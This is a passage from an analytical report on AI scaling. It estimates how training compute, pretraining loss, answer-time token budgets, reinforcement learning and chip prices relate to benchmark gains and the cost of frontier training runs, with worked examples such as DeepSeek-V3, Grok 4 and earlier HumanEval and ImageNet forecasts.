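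In a full-sample fit, errors in the compute estimates fall mainly on closed models at the top of the range, while small open models have documented compute. Suppose a closed model used 1,000 times as much compute as a typical open one, but the analyst records 3,000 times as much. The slope of a line through the two models is then 14% too low. If the true slope on MMLU-Pro is 0.92 in log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, the analyst finds 0.79 and concludes that raising the score from 20% to 40% takes 17 times the compute, when it takes about 12 times.

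Overestimating the growth of compute also leads to underestimating algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues' estimate that methods improved 3.5-fold a year depends on training compute having grown fourfold a year. If compute grew only twofold, methods improved 7-fold. Kaplan's two statements therefore support each other, because if outsiders' compute estimates were increasingly too high, their estimates of algorithmic progress must have been too low.

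This also affects the corrected LessWrong figure of 5.4 times the compute per doubling, which assumes that compute grew fivefold a year and methods improved threefold. If compute grew only threefold a year and methods still improved threefold, the figure falls to 3.9. If compute grew threefold and methods improved fivefold, effective compute grew as fast as originally assumed, and the figure stays at 5.4.

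### What the loss records add

Pretraining loss can be used to follow the early stage of training without knowing its compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). It gives each base model's log-perplexity, another name for loss, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not seen. Log-perplexity is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). GPT-4's figure was about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), so the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%. GPT-6.2 Astra's figure of 0.761 corresponds to about 47%.

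Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the record for METR. They fitted two straight segments to the released models and found a break in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 per year before the break and by 0.156 per year after it, about seven times as fast. 机器之心 gives METR's range for the speed-up as roughly 4 to 10 times.

Sevenfold faster progress in loss implies a much larger change in effective compute. Under a power law with a floor, loss falls at this rate:

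yearly fall in loss = exponent × (loss − floor) × yearly growth in ln(effective compute)

For loss to fall seven times as fast, the logarithm of effective compute must grow somewhat more than seven times as fast, because loss is now nearer its floor. If effective compute for pretraining had been doubling every year, it would have to grow at least 128-fold a year (2^7). Larger training runs could hardly have supplied all of that growth within months, so either methods improved abruptly or OpenAI introduced a backlog of improvements at once.

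The second explanation has some support. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research in a model known as Spud around March 2026. If so, the sevenfold figure reflects catching up and is a poor guide to later progress. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. It also raises doubts about the measurements, because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4 and used only a small sample of code.

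Anthropic's record makes a pure measurement error less likely, since its losses also began to fall faster. They fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. Between April and November 2026 they fell from 0.250 to 0.225, or about 0.043 a year. The last model is unreleased, so its date does not include the usual delay before release, which exaggerates the speed-up. The two companies' losses come from different text, so only changes within each record are comparable.

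Neither record can replace a fit against compute. Raschka wished that OpenAI had also plotted its losses against training FLOP, which would have separated the effect of larger runs from that of better methods.

### Equal loss, different scores

Loss does not capture what happens after pretraining. 机器之心 lists Kaplan's comparison of losses with scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

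| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. On Epoch AI's version of the index, the gap is about 18 points, or nearly four doublings of the time horizon. A gain of that size would take about 280 times the compute according to the estimate from model families, which predate such training.

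GPT-4.5 is especially important to the finding by Mertens and colleagues that compute explains most of the gain at the frontier, because it was the best model they included from the last period. OpenAI's record suggests that it was the company's only model between GPT-4 and 2026 whose pretraining was clearly better than GPT-4's. Yet it scored below o1, which OpenAI had released earlier. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, so their comparison ended at a model that relied unusually heavily on pretraining. If it had ended at o3, extra pretraining would have explained much less of the gain.

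The different dates account for more of the disagreement. That study's data ended in March 2025, and much of the progress Kaplan describes came later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that capabilities rose two to three times as fast among reasoning models as among others on three of its four measures. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running collection of posts, reports that OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. The post suggests this was because both companies had begun large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, Anthropic later than OpenAI.

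Gains attributed to "algorithms" can also include better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. The experiment used far less compute than a frontier run and covered only pretraining, but it suggests that much of what a regression attributes to a developer's methods may come from the quality of its data.

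These gains can still depend on compute. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company could double its research compute, use it to find better methods, and release a stronger model without a larger final training run. A regression on training FLOP would attribute the whole gain to algorithms, even though more compute made it possible.

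On balance, the disclosures are strong evidence against applying the 80 to 90% share to 2026 models. They are much weaker evidence against the full-sample slope of 0.79, which is based mostly on small open models with documented compute and describes the effect of more compute when methods stay the same.

### Scores at larger token budgets

Developers and testers can also raise a score after training by letting the model use more compute when it answers. The model can write a longer chain of reasoning, run and correct its own code, or try again. Analysts usually count this compute in tokens.

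McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect of compute used at answer time for the UK's AI Security Institute. Their main experiment covered three generations of models each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). Each model attempted every task five times without feedback and five times with feedback on whether each submission was correct. The researchers allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, counting input, output and reasoning. When a conversation grew too long, the model replaced the earlier parts with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers, but a second model stopped attempts that kept repeating the same one.

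The table gives the average gain from extending the usual token budget, where the "usual" figure is the upper end of the published range.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget | Extended budget | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
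| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

Using ten times the tokens raised FrontierMath scores by about 12 points, similar to the rise in GPQA scores for each tenfold increase in training compute. But the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely. The two software benchmarks gained little, partly because testers already allow large budgets on them. HealthBench gained little even from a 600-fold increase, so the benefit depends on the task.

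The study also drew on two sets of cybersecurity tests, bringing the total to 12 models. All ten models tested on 71 hacking challenges were still improving as they approached a limit of 50 million tokens.

On Humanity's Last Exam with feedback, repeated submissions raised the share of questions solved 2.03-fold from the first submission to the best result. The gain was 25.2 points, which implies a rise from about 24% to 50%. At the MMLU-Pro slope, a gain of that size would take about 26 times the training compute, but the two tests are too different for this to be more than a rough comparison.

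Feedback on correctness gives models an advantage they often lack in practice, because a user with a new problem usually has no answer key. Without this feedback, the gain was 1.39-fold. In that result, a question still counted as solved if any submission was correct, even if the model could not tell which one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

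### Why the budget has to match

These gains cannot count as a return on training compute, because the trained model was the same at every budget. A developer pays for training once, but the added cost of longer answers recurs with each answer. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a hypothetical model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 10^18 FLOP for an answer of 5 million tokens. A training run of 10^26 FLOP uses as much compute as 100 million such answers.

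A fit confuses the two when newer models have both more training compute and larger token budgets. Suppose the score depends on training compute C and the tokens per answer T in this way:

log-odds of score = constant + b × log₁₀ C + d × log₁₀ T

If tokens rise by a factor of 10^m for each tenfold increase in training compute, a regression that omits tokens gives a slope of b + d × m. With invented values of 0.8 for b, 0.5 for d and 1 for m, the fitted slope is 1.3. Raising a score from 20% to 40% then appears to take 5.7 times the training compute, but it takes 17 times if the token budget is fixed.

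Giving every model the same budget removes this error, but the slope may still depend on which budget the analyst chooses. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally gained more from large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early as the budget grew, while later ones mostly kept improving. A test with a small budget would therefore understate the difference between generations. The researchers recommend comparing models at matched budgets across a wide range, which gives a curve for each model instead of one score.

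Differences in how well models use additional output tokens may also explain why OpenAI's loss suddenly fell faster while capability indexes kept to their trend. METR researchers have suggested this as a hypothesis, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A better base model would raise the indexes less than expected if it gained less from long answers than its predecessors did.

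These effects are hard to separate in past data because, as Epoch AI points out, developers increased answer-time compute, used more reinforcement learning and introduced reasoning tokens within the same few months. Of Epoch's four measures, only WeirdML, which allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. This is consistent with answer-time compute being important, but it could also be because developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such tasks.

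### Reinforcement learning in the training count

Reinforcement learning makes training compute itself harder to count, because the model generates answers as part of its training. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six more. For a model with N parameters that generates G tokens and learns from U of them, a rough total is:

reinforcement learning compute = N × (2G + 6U)

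An analyst who applies the six-times rule to the pretraining text misses all of this. For an invented model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text, the rule gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer then generates 20 trillion tokens and trains on 5 trillion of them, reinforcement learning adds 7 × 10^24 FLOP, and the total is 1.8 times the estimate.

This error runs in the opposite direction to the one Kaplan describes. If reinforcement learning grows from nothing to that share over the three years in the earlier example, recorded compute grows 17-fold instead of 30-fold. The fitted slope then rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and doubling the score appears to take 3.2 times the compute instead of 4. McCandlish says the 10^26 limit includes reinforcement learning, so if an outside estimate covers only pretraining and is still too high, the analyst has overestimated pretraining by more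 than the totals suggest.

Developers also have to decide which compute to count in the total. An older model may write the practice problems and another may grade the answers, though neither is part of the new model's own run. The boundary with pretraining isn't fixed either. Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining loss would encourage developers to use smaller base models with more reinforcement learning, or to move ordinary next-token training into the later stage. Training runs with the same total FLOP can therefore be quite different, and fitting a line to the total means assuming that a FLOP adds as much to the score in one stage as in the other.

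## What a training run costs

To price a training run, an analyst divides its operations by the speed the chips achieve, which gives the chip time, and multiplies that by an hourly price. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, write the conversion this way:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the maximum in the manufacturer's specifications. Utilization is the share of that maximum used for training arithmetic. Chips lose the rest mostly by waiting for data from memory or other chips. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

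Suppose a developer uses 10^26 FLOP on chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, about the speed of an H100. At 40% utilization, each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, so the run takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $139 million. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish in 29 days and one of 10,000 in about 290 days, at the same total cost.

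| Change from the base case | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 million | $139 million |
| Utilization of 20% | 139 million | $278 million |
| Utilization of 50% | 56 million | $111 million |
| $1.50 an hour | 69 million | $104 million |
| $3 an hour | 69 million | $208 million |
| Chips twice as fast at the same hourly price | 35 million | $69 million |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 347 million | $694 million |

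Errors in the inputs to a cost estimate multiply. Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 15 to 35% for pretraining on the H800, an H100 variant with slower memory and slower links between chips, and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Across those ranges, 10^26 FLOP costs between $120 million and $560 million.

Developers of open models sometimes publish their chip-hours, so the 40% can be checked. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, collects several of these figures. The last three columns below combine them with the six-times rule, counting only the parameters each model uses per token.

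| Model | Chip-hours | Training FLOP | Implied utilization | 10^26 FLOP at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.79 million | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% | $170 million |
| Apertus 70B | about 6 million | 6.3 × 10^24 | 29% | $190 million |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | about 1.38 million | 1.2 × 10^24 | 24% | $235 million |

By this measure, the $139 million estimate is a little optimistic. None of the three teams used more than 4,096 chips. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need far more, and the developer would have to keep them all busy at once.

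Reinforcement learning raises the cost further because its utilization is low. Denain and Wu put it at 5 to 20% in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix. If half of the 10^26 FLOP went into reinforcement learning at 10% utilization and half into pretraining at 40%, the run would take 174 million chip-hours and cost $347 million, two and a half times the base case.

### The same run on newer chips

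Nvidia's B200, a later chip than the H100, has a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second in the same number format. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists April 2026 rental prices of $3.68 an hour for the B200 and $2.82 for the H100. At 40% utilization, 10^26 FLOP takes 31 million B200-hours and costs $114 million, or 70 million H100-hours and $198 million. With the H100 still at 40%, the B200 would remain cheaper unless its own utilization fell below about 23%.

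Even for one chip in one week, the rental price depends on how it is measured. In October 2026, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The same run would cost $192 million at the transaction price and $248 million at the advertised price.

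### Three ways to count the cost

Estimating cost from hourly chip rental prices suits developers that rent their chips. But many developers own their chips or have private agreements with a cloud company, and all developers also pay researchers. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared three accounting methods.

Their preferred method charges a run for the value that the hardware loses while the run lasts, plus electricity. The researchers started from the purchase price of the chips, multiplied it by about 1.64 for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the network between servers, and assumed that hardware loses value as fast as newer chips improve:

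value at start = purchase cost × 10^(−0.14 × years since purchase)

hardware cost of run = value at start × 0.32 × chip-hours / 8,760

A chip keeps 72% of its value after one year. The 0.32 is the yearly rate at which the chip is losing value when the run begins, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The cost also includes electricity, calculated from the power the servers draw and scaled up for cooling.

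The cloud method multiplies chip-hours by a historical rental price. Cottier and colleagues usually used the price for a three-year commitment, because custom quotes from cloud companies had been well below list prices.

To estimate the full cost of development, they multiplied the compute of the final run by 1.2 to 4, with a median of 2.2, to cover experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning. They then added pay for research staff, including shares in the company. They took staff numbers from the contributor lists in the models' papers, which had 284 names for GPT-4 and 941 for Google's Gemini Ultra. Few of these people worked on one model full-time, so the researchers had to guess how much of each person's time to count.

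| What the figure covers | GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Final run, hardware depreciation and energy | $40 million | $30 million |
| Final run, cloud rental price | $78 million | $191 million |
| Full development, including staff | about $140–190 million | about $130 million |

Smart AI Trends (2026) repeats cloud prices first published in the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University. The full-development totals are rough calculations from other figures in the study. The GPT-4 total is based on $90 million for hardware over the model's whole development and on hardware's share of the total, which was 47 to 64% for the models studied. The Gemini Ultra total is based on $66 million, which is $30 million times the median factor of 2.2, and on staff's 49% share of the total.

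Cloud prices were about twice as high as depreciation costs on average, but more than six times as high for Gemini Ultra. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and Cottier and colleagues estimated that each one cost the company about $5,000, while an outside customer would have paid Google's rental price. Gemini Ultra was therefore cheaper than GPT-4 based on depreciation, but more than twice as expensive at cloud prices. Renting the chips for Gemini Ultra's final run would have cost more than Google probably spent on the model's entire development.

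Staff accounted for 29 to 49% of development costs across the four models examined this way, which included GPT-3 and Meta's OPT-175B. Excluding equity, the staff share was 19 to 33%. Energy accounted for only 2 to 6% of costs. The staff share was highest for Gemini Ultra, where cheap chips reduced other costs and the very long contributor list may have inflated the staff estimate.

Cottier and colleagues consider their depreciation-based cost estimates for individual models accurate to within a factor of three or four for models trained on Nvidia-type chips, and five for TPUs. They could check their estimates against actual costs for two models. Based on Meta's log, OPT-175B cost $1.98 million, compared with estimates of $1.5 million from cloud prices and $0.7 million from depreciation. Based on the grant and the final run's share of the project's energy, BLOOM, an open model from 2022,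 cost $1.2 million, between the estimates of about $2 million and $0.8 million.

The growth rate of costs depends much less on the method, since a method that doubled every estimate would not change it. Across 41 models that were among the ten largest when released, depreciation costs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9) and cloud costs grew 2.5-fold.

Old cloud prices can distort cost estimates for years. The AI Index puts the cost of Llama 3.1 405B at $170 million. For a run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilization, that implies about $6.40 per chip-hour, close to the $6.62 that SemiAnalysis records for H100s in late 2023. At $2 per chip-hour, the same run would cost $53 million.

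### DeepSeek-V3 for 5.6 million dollars

The Chinese company DeepSeek put the training cost of its V3 model at $5.576 million, and the figure became famous as evidence that frontier models could be cheap. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates it from 2.788 million hours of H800 GPU time at an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. Pretraining cost $5.328 million, teaching the model to handle longer texts cost $238,000, and post-training cost $10,000.

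The chip-hours DeepSeek reported are believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas to the model's size and data and estimates about 2.5 million hours, within roughly 10% of DeepSeek's figure. Its cost estimate is lower, at $2.9 million, almost entirely because it uses a lower hourly price.

DeepSeek stated that its figure covered only the official training run and left out earlier research and trial runs on designs, methods and data. The figure also excludes staff pay. V3 learned some of its reasoning from a model in DeepSeek's R1 series, and the 5,000 chip-hours of post-training almost certainly don't include training that model.

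The hardware cost much more. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. If each chip cost about $30,000, as an H100 did in 2023, the cluster cost around $124 million, including the same allowances for servers and networking that Cottier and colleagues use. That is 22 times the published figure, although DeepSeek could use the chips for other work afterwards. The gap was similar for GPT-4, whose $40 million training run used $800 million of hardware.

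The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI, gives an even smaller figure for V3, about $10,000 for fine-tuning. It lists the model's pretraining costs as unreported, although DeepSeek's paper includes them. Another Chinese developer, MiniMax, priced the reinforcement learning for its M1 model at $0.53 million. That covered three weeks on 512 chips, but excluded the original base model and the 7.5 trillion tokens of further pretraining that came before the reinforcement learning.

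*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's paper on its own open model, emphasizes elapsed time over a dollar figure, which shows some of the work that a price for pretraining leaves out. For one stage of fine-tuning, the researchers tried four learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the parameters), each on 256 chips for 36 hours. Those runs used about 37,000 chip-hours, or $74,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Evaluating and merging the results took another 12 hours. A later stage needed about 18 hours of computing but took several days because the cluster was unstable. These figures don't include the work of developing the training recipe.

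### The research behind the final run

Denain and Wu estimated how much three companies spent on this surrounding work. They estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went into the final training runs of released models. For MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese developers, they took research spending from the documents the companies filed before selling shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. They estimated the cost of the final runs with the FLOP-to-dollar formula, matching each period of spending to the models released one quarter later.

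| Company | Research compute | Final runs' share | Research compute per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |

The last column is one divided by the share. It suggests that the compute for a capability gain costs roughly 4 to 10 times as much as the final training run alone, not counting salaries.

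None of these shares is precise. Press reports put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the latter spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the $1 billion. Without the doubling, final runs would be about 12.5% of the total and the multiple would be 8. The $500 million estimate for final runs also covers several models, including GPT-4o and the video model Sora Turbo, and depends heavily on the estimate for GPT-4.5. That model's run would cost $130 million if cluster size, duration and rental price were all at the low end of what Epoch AI considers plausible, and $1.2 billion if all three were at the high end.

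MiniMax's high share is partly due to Hailuo 02, a video model that Denain and Wu could only estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to 12.2%, close to Z.ai's 12.3%. The 12.2% is a lower bound because Denain and Wu could not also remove the research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's figure excludes hardware that the company owns, so its true share may be lower.

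These multiples are much larger than the factor of 1.2 to 4 that Cottier and colleagues used. That factor covers the computation behind one model, whereas Denain and Wu count everything a company spends on research compute, including basic research and models it never releases. They also measure in dollars rather than FLOP, and experiments get fewer FLOP per dollar than final runs because chips sit idle between jobs and some jobs fail.

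For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP that scores 20% on MMLU-Pro, doubling the score takes 17 times the compute at the full-sample slope, or 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. That much compute costs $236 million at the base-case price. Multiplying this cost by 4 to 10 gives $0.9 billion to $2.4 billion.

The larger figure, $2.4 billion, includes extra research money that goes mostly towards better methods, whereas the 17-fold multiple holds methods fixed. A developer that only scaled up an old recipe could skip many of the experiments and pay closer to $236 million. One that spent $2.4 billion would also expect better methods, so its score should more than double. The multiple of 4 to 10 fits best when a developer keeps its usual mix of training and research as it grows.

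A company that follows others might also need fewer experiments, since it can learn what worked from papers, rumours or the outputs of stronger models. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern and found that MiniMax's high share fits it but Z.ai's share doesn't. They consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion.

### The most expensive runs today

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, puts the cost of compute at about $500 million for current frontier runs and $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. At the B200 price of $114 million per 10^26 FLOP, $1 billion to $10 billion would buy roughly 9 × 10^26 to 9 × 10^27 FLOP.

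Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, is the clearest example of a run at the current level. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours, which cost $490 million at a rent of around $2 an hour. Its estimate from hardware depreciation and electricity is also $490 million, so the twofold gap between the two methods has closed for this run. Under the formula from Cottier and colleagues, an H100 bought for $26,000 in 2025 costs about $52,000 with its share of servers and networking, and depreciates by about $1.93 an hour. Electricity adds 10 to 25 cents an hour, which brings the total close to the rent.

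Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the most of any known run, and 246 million chip-hours. Together, these estimates imply 57% utilization at the H100's standard precision, which is implausibly high for a run that included a lot of reinforcement learning. Either xAI did much of the arithmetic at lower precision, which is faster on the chip, or one of the estimates is wrong. Epoch AI based both largely on xAI's public statements, which it calls vague. At 40% utilization, 5 × 10^26 FLOP would cost about $700 million.

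The cost of the most expensive training runs seems to have grown more slowly than the published trends. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, finds that the cost of the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, from $40 million to about $400 million. That is twofold growth a year. At 2.4-fold a year, the cost would have reached about $740 million by then, and at 3.5-fold, which Epoch AI gives as the current growth rate, it would have reached $2.6 billion. Developers disclose so little that the database may be missing the most expensive runs. But Kaplan's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP suggests that at least some of the slowdown is real.

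At the prices above, a Claude model below that limit cost less than about $200 million to train at 40% utilization. If half of its compute went into reinforcement learning at 10% utilization, it cost at most $350 million at $2 an hour. The $500 million figure is therefore a better estimate of the cost of the largest known runs than of the cost of reaching the frontier. Either amount is small compared with the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, though that total also includes the cost of serving customers.

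### How cheaper chips lower the price

A compute multiple stays the same when chips improve, but its price falls. Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023, after inflation, with a 90% interval from 36 to 66%. It doubles every 1.7 years at that rate. If rents follow, the price of a run M times as large as one that costs P today will be, after t years:

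cost = P × M / 1.49^t

The next table applies this to three multiples from earlier fits. The costs are relative to today's price for the original run.

| Gain and its compute multiple | Cost now | Cost in 2 years | Cost in 5 years | Years until the cost equals P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon doubled, within families: 4.6× | 4.6 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, 20% to 40%: 17× | 17 | 7.7 | 2.3 | 7.1 |
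| MMLU-Pro, 40% to 80%: 185× | 185 | 83 | 25 | 13 |

The wait for the 17-fold run ranges from 5.6 to 9.2 years across Epoch AI's interval. Cheaper chips alone therefore make much larger runs affordable only slowly, and developers have scaled up mainly by spending more. In Epoch AI's breakdown of compute growth since 2018, chips became 1.4 times as fast each year, while developers used 1.7 times as many and trained for 1.5 times as long. Using more chips for longer raised chip-hours 2.6-fold a year, close to the 2.4-fold annual growth in cost that Cottier and colleagues found.

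The 49% average hides uneven progress. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. By late 2025, the Blackwell GB200 delivered 1.76 times as much performance per dollar as the H100. Rental prices give a similar ratio, since the B200 figures above work out to 1.74 times as much compute per dollar. Google's TPU v6e reached 5.9 times, but Epoch AI values it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas the prices Nvidia's customers pay include Nvidia's profit.

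Epoch AI's measure also uses peak speeds and weights each operation by the length of the numbers involved, so a chip can score higher through very low-precision arithmetic that a developer may not be able to use for training. If measured performance per dollar doubles, the price of a training run may therefore fall by less than half.

Chip rents don't always fall as hardware improves. In SemiAnalysis's records, contract prices for an H100 fell from $2.70–$3.40 an hour in early 2023 to $1.45–$1.95 in October 2025. By April 2026 they had risen to $2.10–$2.70, and chips available without a contract had sold out. SemiAnalysis's *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise to demand for Anthropic's models and open models, and to newly funded AI companies looking for chips. A developer that delayed a run from October to April would have paid about 40% more to rent the same chips. By late 2026 sellers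 had unsold servers and rents were falling again, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*.

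## Earlier dollar forecasts of benchmark gains, and how they turned out

In December 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), which estimated how programming ability improves with larger training budgets. It found that raising the budget from $10 million to $100 million had increased the share of working programs from about 65% to 75%, and projected about 80% for $1 billion and about 90% for $1 trillion. When the report came out, a system built on GPT-4 was already above 94%.

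### How the programming forecast worked

The benchmark was HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with hidden tests. OpenAI introduced it in 2021 along with Codex, a model that solved 28.8% of the problems on its first attempt (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, *Vibe Coding*, 2026).

Lohn took the curve from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI had set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and fitted this equation to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

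−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Here C is training compute, and the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that solve a given problem. OpenAI recorded its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. They were mostly accurate, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group of problems.

OpenAI's published graph covers only the third-easiest group, which has 23 problems. Lohn multiplied each model's share of GPT-4's compute by $100 million, OpenAI's rough figure for GPT-4's cost. He also converted the average logarithm of the pass rates back into a percentage. This percentage is a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when problems differ in difficulty. For example, pass rates of 100% and 25% have an ordinary average of 62.5% but a geometric mean of 50%.

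OpenAI's equation does not reproduce all of Lohn's figures, but they fit a version with a floor of about 0.05 on the left-hand side. The last two columns are reconstructed from the 64% and 74% that Lohn gives for the two smaller budgets.

| Training cost | Lohn's figure | Power law, no floor | Power law, floor of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| $100 million | 74% | 74% | 74% |
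| $1 billion | about 80% | 82% | 81% |
| $1 trillion | just over 91% | 94% | 91% |

The floor greatly affects the estimated cost of scores near the top. Lohn calculated that reaching 94.4% by scale alone would cost over a quadrillion dollars. The reconstruction without a floor gives $1.6 trillion, while the one with a floor gives $4.5 quadrillion, almost 3,000 times as much, even though the two curves agree at $10 million and $100 million. A floor of 0.05 also caps the pass rate at about 95%, so no budget would be enough to reach 96%.

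### Ninety percent without the trillion dollars

The 94.4%, which Lohn reported alongside the forecast, was the HumanEval record in November 2023, set by a system that used GPT-4 with adaptations for programming. Lohn concluded that "researcher ingenuity can outperform large-scale investment". At the assumed $100 million, training GPT-4 cost a ten-thousandth of the trillion dollars. The lower estimates by Cottier and colleagues widen the gap slightly.

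By April 2025, a debugging system built on OpenAI's o1 held the record at 99.4%, or all but one of the 164 problems, according to *Web-Bench* (2025). OpenAI has not published o1's training cost, but Denain and Wu estimate that all of OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost about $500 million in total. Even Grok 4, the most expensive known training run, cost around half of the $1 billion forecast for a score of 80%.

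Despite these results, the curve could still be an accurate description of scaling. It covered single attempts by models that OpenAI trained with one set of methods, whereas a debugging system can revise a program before submitting it. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits a similar equation, with a floor, to pass rates on school mathematics problems. The floor disappears and the exponent on compute rises when only one of many attempts has to succeed. A cap estimated from single attempts may therefore not apply to a system that tries repeatedly.

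Some of the rise may come from memorization rather than better programming. HumanEval has been public since 2021. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, reports that popular code benchmarks overlap substantially with public training text and that models score higher on the overlapping problems. But memorization after 2023 can't explain the 94.4%, because both scores in Lohn's comparison came from GPT-4.

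The forecast also held the price of compute fixed. If performance per dollar rises 49% a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a run that cost $1 trillion in 2023 would cost about $300 billion three years later. This price drop helps far less than changing how people use the model.

### The price of fewer errors on ImageNet

A similar problem affects an older forecast for image recognition. For *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues collected 1,058 research papers and compared error rates with the amount of computation used in five areas. Their most detailed results are for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

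The paper counts halving the error rate as doubling performance, and found that compute rose with the ninth power of performance. Halving the error rate therefore takes 2^9, or 512, times the compute. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent is 7 to 13.9, which means between 128 and about 15,000 times the compute.
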